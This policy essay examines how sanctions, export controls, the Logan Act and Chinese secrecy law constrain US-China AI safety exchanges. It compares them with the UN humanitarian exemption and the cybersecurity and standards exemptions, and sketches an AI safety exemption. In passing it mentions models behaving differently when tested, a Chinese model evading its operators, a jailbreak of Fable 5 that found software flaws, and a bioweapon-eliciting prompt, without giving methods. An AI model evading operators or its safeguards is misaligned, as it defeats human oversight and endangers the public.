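Judges were less deferential in 2025 and 2026, when Americans challenged President Trump's February 2025 order against the International Criminal Court (ICC). The administration treated legal advice and evidence as banned services.

In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from punishing two human rights advocates for such help. They had stopped all their work with the International Criminal Court in February (*Order granting PI*, 2025). On July 30, Judge Jesse Furman in New York ruled for Gabor Rona and his fellow professor. Furman found that the executive order restricted speech based on its content, because the two could speak freely unless their words benefited the court's prosecutor (SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons*). Such a restriction survives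 only if the government shows that it serves a compelling need and is closely tailored to that need. Just Security reports that the government had not offered enough evidence to justify this one. Furman also gave no weight to OFAC's assurance on its website that it doesn't punish protected speech.

These rulings left the sanctions on foreigners in place. But in May 2026 another judge blocked the sanctions on Albanese herself, in a suit by her husband and child. Reason's *Judge Stops U.S. Treasury From Sanctioning Someone's Speech* (2026) quotes the finding that she had "done nothing more than speak".

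Furman also issued the November 2026 ruling that extended the protection to all Americans, in a suit that two advocacy groups had filed in July. The ruling also covers sharing information with Albanese and three sanctioned Palestinian organizations, Hurowitz reports. The case took four months, which is fast for a lawsuit but would be slow in a crisis. While the suit was pending, the government escalated by announcing on October 9 that it would sanction the ICC as a whole, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*. The ruling's nationwide scope may not survive an appeal, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who are not parties to a case.

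The ICC cases would help an American who gives a sanctioned Chinese official an opinion about AI policy. They would help much less if the American showed a sanctioned laboratory how to make its models more reliable. The government could plausibly say that such advice strengthens a military rival, and a court might find the case closer to *Holder*. No appeals court has yet decided where an AI dialogue would fall between the ICC cases and *Holder*.

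### Reducing the risk

Briefing officials beforehand is the best protection against the Logan Act, because permission from the executive branch removes an element of the crime. In 1961 a private American committee offered Cuba tractors in exchange for prisoners from the Bay of Pigs invasion. A Justice Department lawyer thought the talks might have been legally doubtful if President Kennedy had not said he had no objection. An organizer today would do well to get a similar statement in writing, since an official's silence is not clear permission. But permission under the Logan Act is not a sanctions license, and asking for it gives the government a chance to object.

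A lawyer can check the guest list against the SDN list and the terrorist list, review who pays for what, and warn participants not to take on tasks for the other side. This costs little compared with a lawsuit, but it can make a meeting duller if the lawyer strikes every subject on which the two governments disagree.

Meeting in a third country offers limited protection, because the Logan Act applies to American citizens "wherever" they are, and sanctions and the material-support ban also apply to them abroad. A meeting in Geneva does keep participants out of reach of the rival's police. In December 2018, days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive, China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst who had regularly met Chinese officials and scholars for the International Crisis Group. He spent more than 1,000 days in custody on spying charges.

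### What Chinese participants risk

Chinese participants have more to fear from their own country's law, which applies to them even in Geneva and can be enforced when they return. Under China's criminal code, illegally giving state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners normally carries a sentence of five to ten years in prison, and the gravest cases can carry the death penalty. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets. In 2024, a revised secrets law added a duty to protect "work secrets", meaning less sensitive official information that could still do harm if leaked.

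These categories are broad enough to include much of what participants in a safety dialogue would find useful. An engineer who describes how a Chinese model evaded its operators in a test could be revealing a work secret, or intelligence if a foreign government would want the information. Participants may also be unable to tell in advance whether information is secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist, received an eight-year sentence in 2010 for helping his employer buy a database on Chinese oil wells, which the authorities reportedly classified only after the sale. Chinese scholars have received longer sentences. Lu Jianhua, a sociologist at a state research academy, was sentenced to 20 years in 2006, after a closed trial, for passing secrets to a Hong Kong journalist.

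Official approval is the main protection. The secrets law lets Chinese agencies share secrets with foreigners if a higher authority approves and the foreigners sign a confidentiality agreement, much like an OFAC specific license. For ordinary talks, participants usually rely on their employer's permission and keep to positions their superiors have already cleared. An American may then learn little that isn't in a published paper, though a cleared position can still help show what Beijing would accept.

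A precaution that protects one participant can put the other at risk. An American who briefs the State Department before and after a meeting is safer under the Logan Act, but Chinese investigators may see those briefings as intelligence gathering, with the Chinese participant as the source. Official approval makes a Chinese professor safer at home, but it also makes the professor look more like an agent of the Chinese government to an American prosecutor. Organizers can ease the problem by giving officials on both sides the same written agenda before anyone travels.

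## The standing humanitarian exemption in UN sanctions

Almost every exemption that scientists rely on is part of one country's law, so that country can change it alone. Aid agencies have had a more durable exemption since December 2022, when the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes worldwide. The Council's decisions bind all member states, and no government can repeal the exemption by itself. Supporters of AI safety exchange might reasonably want a similar exemption.

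### Aid under an asset freeze

When the Council freezes someone's assets, states must also stop people from giving that person money or goods, even indirectly. An aid agency can break this rule in its ordinary work. It may have to pay a road toll to an armed group whose leader is on a sanctions list, or pay nurses through a ministry that a listed person runs.

For a long time, the usual remedy was to ask permission for each payment or shipment. A committee of all fifteen Council members decided these requests by consensus, so a single member could delay an answer by asking for more details. Banks were another obstacle. A bank earns a few dollars on a transfer to a clinic in Somalia but may face a large fine if some of the money reaches a listed group, so it has good reason to refuse even a lawful transfer.

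The Security Council exempted aid to Somalia from its sanctions in 2010, but most of its sanctions had no such exemption when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Men on the UN sanctions list soon became ministers. The ICRC (2022), the Red Cross organization that works in war zones, reports that donors cited their own sanctions laws as an obstacle to supporting some of its projects, and some cut aid they still wanted to give.

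On December 22, 2021, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2615, which exempted humanitarian aid and "other activities that support basic human needs" in Afghanistan. The United States drafted the resolution, and an early version included a time limit. China's representative called this the most "legally, logically and logistically" problematic of several unwelcome provisions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2615 (2021), Enabling Provision of Humanitarian Aid* (2021). The final text required only a review after one year, so the exemption continued without another vote.

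### What Resolution 2664 permits

A year later Ireland and the United States proposed a similar exemption for all UN asset freezes. Fifty-three states co-sponsored it. The Council adopted it on December 9, 2022, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had paralyzed its work on other subjects (Chatham House, *Humanitarian exceptions*, 2022). All five permanent members voted in favor (UN Security Council, 2022), and India abstained.

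Resolution 2664 permits people to provide and process money, goods and services needed for timely humanitarian aid or for other work that supports basic human needs. The word "process" matters because it covers the bank as well as the charity. Unlike the Afghan exemption, which has no list of users, it applies to particular kinds of provider, set out in the text reproduced by Konstandakis, in *UN Security Council, Resolution 2664 on Humanitarian Exemptions to UN Sanctions Regime*:

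- UN bodies and other international organizations
- humanitarian organizations with observer status at the UN General Assembly, such as the ICRC, and their members
- nongovernmental organizations that have public funding and take part in aid plans or appeals the UN coordinates
- the employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners of all these, while they act in that role
- anyone else whom a sanctions committee adds

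A village charity that works outside the UN's plans therefore has no protection unless it partners with a larger agency. The United Arab Emirates voted for the resolution but warned that the exemption might leave out some genuine humanitarian organizations.

The exemption also covers only asset freezes. An agency that wants to send a water pump to North Korea still needs a committee's approval, because the UN ban on selling machinery to that country is a separate measure.

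Aid providers no longer have to wait for permission, but in return they must make "reasonable efforts" to keep benefits from reaching people on the sanctions lists. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, its most senior aid official, briefs each sanctions committee once a year on the aid delivered, any money diverted and any obstacles. The Council asks providers to answer the coordinator's questions within 60 days.

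| Resolution | Vote | What it exempts aid from | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2615 (December 2021) | 15–0 | The asset freeze on the Taliban and their associates | None; review after one year |
| 2664 (December 2022) | 14–0, one abstention | All other UN asset freezes, present and future | None, except two years for ISIL and al-Qaida |
| 2761 (December 2024) | 15–0 | The asset freeze on ISIL and al-Qaida | None |

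### Why it is hard to end

Resolution 2664's exemption has no end date for most UN sanctions, so any permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing its repeal. If an arrangement needs renewal, a permanent member can end it with a veto. In July 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of an arrangement that let the UN bring aid into northwestern Syria from Turkey without the Syrian government's consent. The arrangement lapsed, though Syria then allowed the deliveries under conditions it set.

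The exemption from the ISIL and al-Qaida sanctions was due to expire in December 2024. The Council had granted it for only two years because members were most nervous about aid in places where those groups operate. Switzerland and the United States proposed making it permanent, and the Council agreed unanimously. India, the only country to abstain in 2022, had left the Council by then.

Other members still asked for changes. Security Council Report (2024), which follows the Council's negotiations, reports that wording on the aid's "impact on beneficiaries" was added to address Russian concerns, and that France apparently asked for regular briefings. The draft, the UN Security Council's *Switzerland and United States of America* (2024), also included a request that aid providers "eliminate or in any event minimize" benefits to listed groups, while the 2022 request was only to minimize them.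 In return for a permanent exemption, the agencies took on a slightly heavier duty, which seems worthwhile for them.

The exemption applies to future asset freezes unless the Council explicitly decides otherwise, so the Council could more easily avoid it by excluding it from a new sanctions program. A permanent member that objected could veto the whole program, but it might want the sanctions more than the exemption.

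### Turning it into national law

Banks obey national law, so the resolution did little for an agency until governments changed their own rules. On December 20, 2022, eleven days after the vote, OFAC added general licenses to many of its sanctions programs. The licenses cover the official business of the US government and of certain international organizations, various projects run by nongovernmental organizations, and trade in food and medicine. In February 2023 the European Union added the exemption to several programs that carry out UN sanctions, including those on Somalia, Yemen and Haiti, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Humanitarian Exemption*. The EU later added similar exemptions, some with end dates, to some of the sanctions it imposes independently of the UN.

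OFAC went beyond the Council's requirements by adding the licenses to programs unconnected to the UN and by covering education, environmental protection and peacebuilding in its license for nongovernmental organizations. But these are ordinary general licenses, no more secure than the academic ones for Iran were. Under Resolution 2664, aid does not violate the Council's own asset freezes, though the resolution does not clearly forbid the United States from restricting the same aid under American sanctions.

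China's representative raised this weakness on the day of the vote, arguing that the greatest legal risk to aid agencies came from individual countries' sanctions, not the Council's. Russia made a similar complaint, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption* (2022). Both governments were right about the gap, though as targets of Western sanctions they had an interest in pointing it out.

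The exemption also does not cover counter-terrorism laws. *Res. 2664 and Counterterrorism Measures* (2024) points out that the Council separately requires states to suppress the financing of terrorism and criminalize support for it, and that these duties also hamper aid. In the United States, the ban on material support for terrorist organizations exempts medicine and religious materials, but not food or training. An aid worker who teaches first aid to members of such a group could still be prosecuted, even if the asset freeze no longer prohibits the work.

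### The licenses for Iran in autumn 2026

When the United States tightened sanctions on Iran in August 2026, OFAC suspended the academic licenses but kept the main license for selling food and medicine to Iran. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026), a law firm's review of the August measures, notes that certain humanitarian licenses remained in place. The longer list of suspended provisions that OFAC published on September 8 also omits the food and medicine license. On September 24, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026), OFAC published its regular report on applications to sell such goods to Iran, although the report covered only April to June, before the suspensions. OFAC does not seem to have suspended the license since.

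The license survived partly because of the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000, which normally stops a president from imposing new unilateral restrictions on food and medicine unless Congress approves. However, the act makes an exception for countries against which American forces are involved in hostilities. The administration could have invoked that exception at almost any time since February 2026, so the act alone does not explain why the license survived.

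Another pair of licenses suggests that the subject also mattered. On the same day in September 2013, OFAC issued General License E, for certain charitable work in Iran, and General License F, for sports exchanges. Both have the same legal form, and OFAC could suspend either with a single sentence. In August 2026 it suspended the sports license and left the charitable one off its lists.

OFAC also suspended the license for personal remittances. A daughter in Los Angeles could no longer rely on it to send her mother in Shiraz money for a prescription, although an American company could still sell the medicine to an Iranian pharmacy. The protected transactions did not cover every humanitarian need, and mostly involved goods that Congress had named long before the war.

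### Whether payments and aid improved

The UN exemption gave agencies a clear answer for lawyers and donors who had been unsure what sanctions allowed. There seems to be no good count of bank transfers refused before and after the exemption, and the amount of aid is a poor substitute because it depends on many things besides sanctions law. Under the same exemption, donors gave most of what the UN asked for Afghanistan in 2022 and a much smaller share in 2023. In 2025 the United States ended nearly all its aid to Afghanistan, citing the risk that the Taliban would benefit, and it did not need to change Resolution 2615 to do so.

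Iran's experience gives little reason to expect that banks will cooperate just because trade is legal. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on several Iranian banks, including one that had recently handled most payments for humanitarian imports. Cunningham (2018), in *Fresh sanctions on Iran are already choking off medicine imports, economists say*, reported that foreign companies were pulling back from the medicine trade although American rules allowed it. OFAC has since tried to reassure them with guidance, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Frequently Asked Questions (Excerpts)*, that foreigners who sell food or medicine to Iran generally do not risk American sanctions. But the guidance excludes dealings with certain listed parties, and a cautious bank may not want to check whether its customers' customers are among them.

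Sanctions that are not exempt also affect patients, because an exemption for medicine does not help much if the rest of the embargo leaves people unable to pay for it. DW's *Iran medicine shortages worsened by war* (2026) describes Iranians searching several pharmacies for a drug and others abandoning prescriptions they can no longer afford. The war had also disrupted supply routes and damaged health facilities, so sanctions were only one cause.

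### The fear of diversion

India abstained in 2022 because it feared that terrorist groups would exploit the exemption. Its representative told the Council that listed groups in South Asia had reappeared as charities to raise money and recruit fighters, and that the resolution gave the Council's monitoring team too small a role. The concern is serious, since the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an American audit office, reported in 2025 that the Taliban used force and other means to steer aid where they wanted it.

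The Council knew about this risk and accepted some of it. HLS PILAC's *Interpretive Note on Resolution 2664* (2023), written by a Harvard program on the law of armed conflict, interprets the resolution as rejecting "zero-tolerance", so that aid may go ahead even if a listed person might gain something from it. This choice matters because an exemption that ended whenever a listed group obtained a sack of flour would be useless in the places that need it most.

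It is harder to establish how much aid is diverted. The yearly briefings depend largely on information from the agencies, which may lose donors if they report large losses. The stronger outside monitor that India proposed would have made the exemption more credible, but it might have brought back some of the delays.

### Comparing aid with AI safety exchange

Humanitarian aid won its exemption because of four features, and AI safety exchange shares them only in part.

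**A basis in the law of war.** States accepted duties concerning humanitarian relief long before Resolution 2664. For example, the Fourth Geneva Convention requires a warring state to let medical supplies for civilians through to its enemy's territory, subject to conditions. Because these duties apply when states are fighting, the claim for humanitarian aid gets stronger as relations worsen. No comparable duty protects scientific contact. The nearest text is probably the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose parties "recognize the benefits" of international scientific cooperation. This is a weak obligation, and although China has ratified the covenant, the United States has only signed it. The law of war also requires many states to check whether their new weapons are lawful, but it doesn't require them to help an enemy check its own.

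**Identifiable users.** The Council could define who was exempt because aid agencies already worked through UN plans and appeals. A bank can check whether a charity belongs to one of these, but it has no similar way to check whether an engineer is an AI safety researcher. The same engineer may also spend one month making a model more capable and the next testing it for dangerous behavior. This is the easiest of the four to fix because governments could name particular institutes, though they would leave out many good researchers, as the Council left out many small charities.

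**Visible victims.** When the United States introduced Resolution 2615, it told the Council that 24 million Afghans faced food insecurity as winter began. Diplomats who blocked aid would have had to answer for people already going hungry. If they cancel a workshop on testing AI models, nobody can point to the accident it would have prevented. A serious accident might change this, but it might also lead each government to blame the other and cut contact further. Even the risk to passengers on Iranian airliners, which is easy to picture, did not save OFAC's provision for aircraft safety in September 2026.

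**Low military value.** Relief can help an enemy's military, since food that reaches civilians can free other food for soldiers. The Geneva rule therefore lets a state refuse passage if it has serious reason to fear that the supplies would give the enemy's war effort or economy a definite advantage. A published paper on how chatbots fail might pass such a test, but a method for making the AI in a drone more reliable plainly would not. Diversion of research is also harder to limit than diversion of food. An agency can count its sacks of flour at the warehouse and again at the village, and stop the next delivery if too many are missing, but a laboratory that has learned a technique can keep using it even if all further exchange stops.

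Unlike relief for an enemy's civilians, AI safety exchange may also protect the country that shares the knowledge. But that benefit is a less stable basis for an exemption than a treaty duty toward civilians, because officials can reassess it in each crisis.

A scientific exemption modeled on Resolution 2664 would also have no UN asset freeze to apply to between the United States and China. The Security Council does not impose sanctions on either country, because each could veto them. Each government can tighten its own restrictions without asking the Council.

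## How the rules apply to AI safety exchange, and what an exemption for it could look like

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI accidents, but researchers who want to work together to prevent them still face the same export controls, visa rules and company contracts.

### The official talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that the two countries agreed to one after the summit. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that they had not formalized it at the time. On September 20, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed.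 Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

Xi visited Washington later that week. On September 26 both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" in official documents where most people say "artificial intelligence".)

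The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for cooperation on safety, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect the same day.

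None of these steps appears to have changed an export rule, a sanction or a visa ban. The incident channel is for officials, and Lim and Kok point out that companies have no part in it. If an American model fails dangerously, an official may therefore be able to warn Beijing, but the engineer who understands the failure may still need separate permission to explain it. Researchers Washington invites to the talks gain some protection from the Logan Act, because the executive branch has approved the contact, but the invitation does not replace any export license they need.

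The laboratories these researchers would most want to talk to are also under suspicion. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. China called the accusation groundless.

### One researcher and six exchanges

Suppose a researcher at a California nonprofit studies whether AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. The researcher has no federal grant, and an American AI company has given the nonprofit early access to a model. The researcher wants to compare findings with a counterpart at a company laboratory in Beijing that is not on any American list.

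Export controls don't cover published information, so the researcher can send a paper that is already on the nonprofit's website and discuss its contents. The same rule lets authors send a draft meant for publication to other scientists doing fundamental research. The draft would lose this protection if the nonprofit decided to keep the findings private, perhaps because they describe a trick that makes the model ignore its safety training.

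Unpublished test results are a harder case because they concern a company's model. The fundamental research exclusion will not cover them if the researcher's contract with the company lets it block publication. Most such results still wouldn't be on any control list, so the researcher could probably send them to an unlisted laboratory without a license. Results that show how to make the model write programs for breaking into computers might need a license. The contract would be a bigger obstacle than the export rules. The company could sue, and passing on its trade secrets can be a crime.

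Much the same rules apply to the code that runs the tests. If the researcher posts it on a public website, export controls generally no longer apply to it, and the counterpart can download it. Private code needs to be checked against the control list unless the research exclusion covers it. Code for testing a model's hacking ability needs the most care because it may include controlled tools.

Model weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The researcher probably can't share the company's weights, even by accident, because outside testers usually send questions to the company's servers and never hold a copy. But the researcher could alter an open model, whose weights are already public, and publish the new version, which export controls generally would not cover.

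No exemption covers the last exchange, in which each spends a week in the other's office. The counterpart needs a visa and perhaps the Chinese government's permission to travel. In California, the two can talk freely about research meant for publication, but a whiteboard showing the company's unpublished designs could reveal controlled technology. When the American visits Beijing, taking a laptop counts as exporting it and any unpublished technology on it.

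If the laboratory in Beijing were on a US list, some of these answers would change.

| What they share | Laboratory on no list | Laboratory on the Entity List | Laboratory on the SDN list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, but advice on using it may be a service |
| Draft meant for publication | Exempt | Exempt | Writing it together probably needs an OFAC license |
| Unpublished results that the nonprofit is free to publish | Exempt | Exempt | Probably a prohibited service |
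| Unpublished results that the company can suppress | Usually no license needed | BIS license needed | OFAC license needed |
| Public test code | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt, but help with running it is not |
| Private test code outside the research exclusion | Usually no license needed | BIS license needed | OFAC license needed |
| Closed model weights | Probably no license needed, unless BIS has demanded one | BIS license needed | OFAC license needed |
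| Office visit | Visa; license for any controlled technology shown | Visa; license for anything shown that no exemption covers | Hosting is probably a prohibited service |

The Entity List already includes organizations that an American safety researcher might want to contact. BIS added Zhipu AI in January 2025, eight months after AI developers made safety commitments in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first signatories. Two months later, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on the dangers of advanced AI.

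For open research, an Entity List listing makes little difference, but an SDN listing would still restrict the American's help.

### Model weights after the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed it. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed the entry for model weights, so the control list no longer has an entry specific to them.

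Closed weights are still subject to the EAR. A company needs a license to send them to a laboratory on the Entity List or to support certain military uses. BIS can also require a license by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public notice.

Anthropic, a leading American AI company, received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. It ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review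 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The letter had a doubtful legal basis. Someone who uses a hosted model sends it questions and receives answers, but never the weights or the source code. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export at all, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service and has said that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government's best reply is that a rival with enough answers can train a copy through distillation. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and BIS does not treat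 showing someone the program as a deemed export.

Congress may settle the question against open access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). For now, an American company probably needs no license to let a Chinese laboratory test its model for dangerous behavior by sending it questions, as long as no letter forbids it. But the June letter shows that one official can stop such access within hours. Rozenshtein also warns that controls on weights could keep a company's foreign staff from fixing the problem that worried the government.

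The November rule has little effect on small joint tests. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than most safety evaluations need. However, the threshold may count all of a data center's work for Chinese customers, so a cautious operator could refuse even a small job for a Chinese laboratory to stay below it.

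### Company secrecy

Some of the most revealing safety research takes place inside AI companies or under contract to them. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Companies often reserve the right to block outside testers from publishing such work. If Anthropic had that right, the testers' findings did not qualify for the research exclusion, even if they were harmless.

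No export rule requires this secrecy. A company can bring much of its safety research under the exclusion by deciding to publish it, and could send most of what it holds back to an unlisted Chinese laboratory without a license. It keeps this research private because competitors would learn from it, or because releasing it would embarrass the company or help attackers.

Concern about attackers is the best of these reasons, and it shows why the exclusion is a poor fit for AI safety. Suppose an American company discovers a prompt that makes both its own model and a Chinese one help with biological weapons. Publishing the prompt would satisfy the exclusion but would also make it available to terrorists. Telling only the Chinese developer would be much safer, but the warning would not count as fundamental research. If that developer were Zhipu, the American company might need a license before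 explaining the problem in useful detail.

Secrecy is also uneven between the two countries. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that American developers of the most advanced models have traditionally kept their weights private. Many leading Chinese laboratories publish theirs, so an American researcher can download a Chinese model and examine how it works without asking permission, while a Chinese researcher can only send prompts to the leading American models, and only where the company offers access.

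The law still contributes to the secrecy. A company lawyer who remembers the June letter has little reason to approve a call with researchers in Beijing, even if no rule forbids it. But an exemption written only for open research would not cover findings that companies choose to keep private.

### Separating safety from capability

Any exemption for safety exchange relies on officials being able to tell safety knowledge from knowledge that makes a rival's AI more powerful. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks they often can. He suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". He would start with limited sharing of information about new threats, and of ways to test whether a model can design pathogens or evade its operators. If the technical details seemed too risky to share,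 the two sides could discuss their general approach instead.

Sheehan argues that American officials can learn from a conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a danger, even if they don't trust those counterparts' promises. He also doubts that the United States will always know more than China, since Chinese researchers may make the next advance in testing. But he rejects any bargain in which China offers more safety in return for chips.

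His percentages are hard to use because there is no agreed unit for measuring safety. The effect of a technique also depends on who receives it, since a small gain in capability matters more if it removes the one problem holding a laboratory back.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compare areas of research by whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They consider verification and shared protocols the most suitable areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, without seeing the system itself. Shared protocols include agreed steps for handling an incident. Evaluations are riskier, because testing for a dangerous ability often means drawing it out of the model first. A rival also learns from the results which behavior the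 other side can't detect.

Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, were more cautious in 2025. They expected strong incentives to compete over highly capable AI, and saw room for cooperation mainly on narrow dangers that threaten both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. Their view is compatible with that of Bucknall and colleagues, who describe what the two countries could share safely, while Chase and Marcellino consider what the governments would want to share.

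The Fable dispute shows how difficult these judgments are, since two sides in the same country had discussed the same technique but could not agree on whether it was dangerous. Someone got the model to find software flaws despite its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that defenders used the same ability every day.

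Safety and capability therefore can't be separated by topic alone, and the form of the knowledge matters more. A warning that a certain training method teaches models to deceive reveals less than the data and code behind the discovery, much as the general idea of a coded lock on a warhead revealed less than the lock's design. An exemption could reasonably protect warnings and general methods while leaving weights, detailed attack tools and training code under the ordinary rules.

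### The exemption for computer security

Export law already has an exemption for sharing dangerous technical knowledge for a protective purpose. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict software for breaking into computers and the technology for developing it. When BIS proposed its own version in 2015, companies and security researchers objected in hundreds of comments. They said that an engineer who found a flaw in a foreign product might need a license to tell its maker how attackers could exploit it, and that attackers could act while the engineer waited for the license.

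BIS did not adopt the proposal. American negotiators renegotiated the controls with the other countries, and in December 2017 the group agreed to exclude two activities. BIS adopted the controls, with these exceptions, in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022.

The first exception, for vulnerability disclosure, covers finding a flaw, reporting it to people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, and analyzing it with them, as long as the purpose is to resolve it. The second, for cyber incident response, covers exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Neither requires publication. Both depend on why someone shares the information and what the recipient can do with it, and they suit AI safety warnings much better than the research exclusion does.

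The exceptions have limits that an AI version would need to address. They cover technical knowledge but not the attack software itself, for which BIS has a separate license exception with more conditions. Microsoft complained that some of those conditions would discourage cooperation because companies would have to find out whether a foreign researcher was working for a government, but BIS kept them. The exceptions also remove information from only one entry on the control list. The information remains subject to the EAR, so sending it to a company on the Entity List can still require a license.

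BIS dealt with that last problem in Huawei's case. After it listed the company in 2019, American engineers still needed to warn Huawei about flaws in equipment that telephone networks around the world were using. BIS first allowed this under a temporary license. When the license expired in August 2020, BIS permanently authorized Americans to tell Huawei about security flaws, but only where this was critical to keeping existing networks reliable. It did this while the United States was trying to drive Huawei out of those networks.

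### The exemption for technical standards

The Huawei listing also disrupted the committees that write technical standards, such as those for mobile phones. In these committees, engineers from competing companies have to explain their technology to one another. After May 2019, American companies did not know whether they could do this with Huawei's engineers in the room, and some stopped taking part. Huawei's engineers kept attending, so the restriction was giving Huawei more influence over the standards.

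In June 2020 BIS allowed Americans to release certain technology to Huawei without a license to develop standards. In September 2022 it extended the exemption to every organization on the Entity List and added some software, and in 2024 it revised the provisions again. The 2022 version covers technology and software subject to few or no other controls, along with some encryption. Participants must be developing, revising or applying a voluntary standard, and must intend it to be published.

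Some AI safety exchange may already qualify. American and Chinese experts both take part in SC 42, the international standards committee on AI. If they were writing a standard for testing whether a model resists its operators, an American could probably explain an unpublished test method to a colleague from Zhipu without a license. The exemption would not cover a private warning about one company's model, because nobody intends to publish it as a standard.

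BIS adopted both exemptions because its rules were hurting Americans. Security engineers could not fix products that Americans used, and American companies were losing influence to a Chinese rival. An AI safety exemption would be easier to win if its supporters could point to a similar harm, such as a warning that arrived late because a lawyer had to check the Entity List. Such an example would probably persuade more officials than an appeal to the value of science.

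### Four ways to write an AI safety exemption

A sensible exemption might follow the structure of the one for vulnerability disclosure. It could let Americans report dangerous behavior in an AI model to people who can correct it or protect other models from the same failure, and analyze the behavior with them. It could exclude closed weights and working attack tools. To reduce the risk of abuse, it could require participants to keep records, or limit detailed analysis to institutes the government names, much as the UN exemption covers only certain aid providers.

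**A regulation** would be the quickest way to adopt the exemption, because BIS could add it to the EAR without waiting for Congress. Where BIS put the exemption would matter as much as how it was worded. An exception to one entry on the control list would not override the Entity List or an "is informed" letter. If BIS instead put the exemption in the part that defines what is subject to the EAR, next to the research exclusion, neither could apply to the exempt information. But BIS could delete the exemption as quickly as it wrote it, and the regulation would not protect anyone from OFAC's sanctions.

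**A general license** from OFAC would cover that gap. It would do little at first, because OFAC has not imposed a general embargo on China and export rules are the main restriction on exchange with Chinese laboratories. But OFAC could put a Chinese laboratory on the SDN list overnight, and the people who know how to fix its models might then be unable to help. OFAC could write the license in advance and apply it across its sanctions programs, as it did for humanitarian work in December 2022. Critics could fairly say that OFAC would suspend the license in the crisis it was written for, and OFAC's treatment of aircraft safety in Iran supports them.

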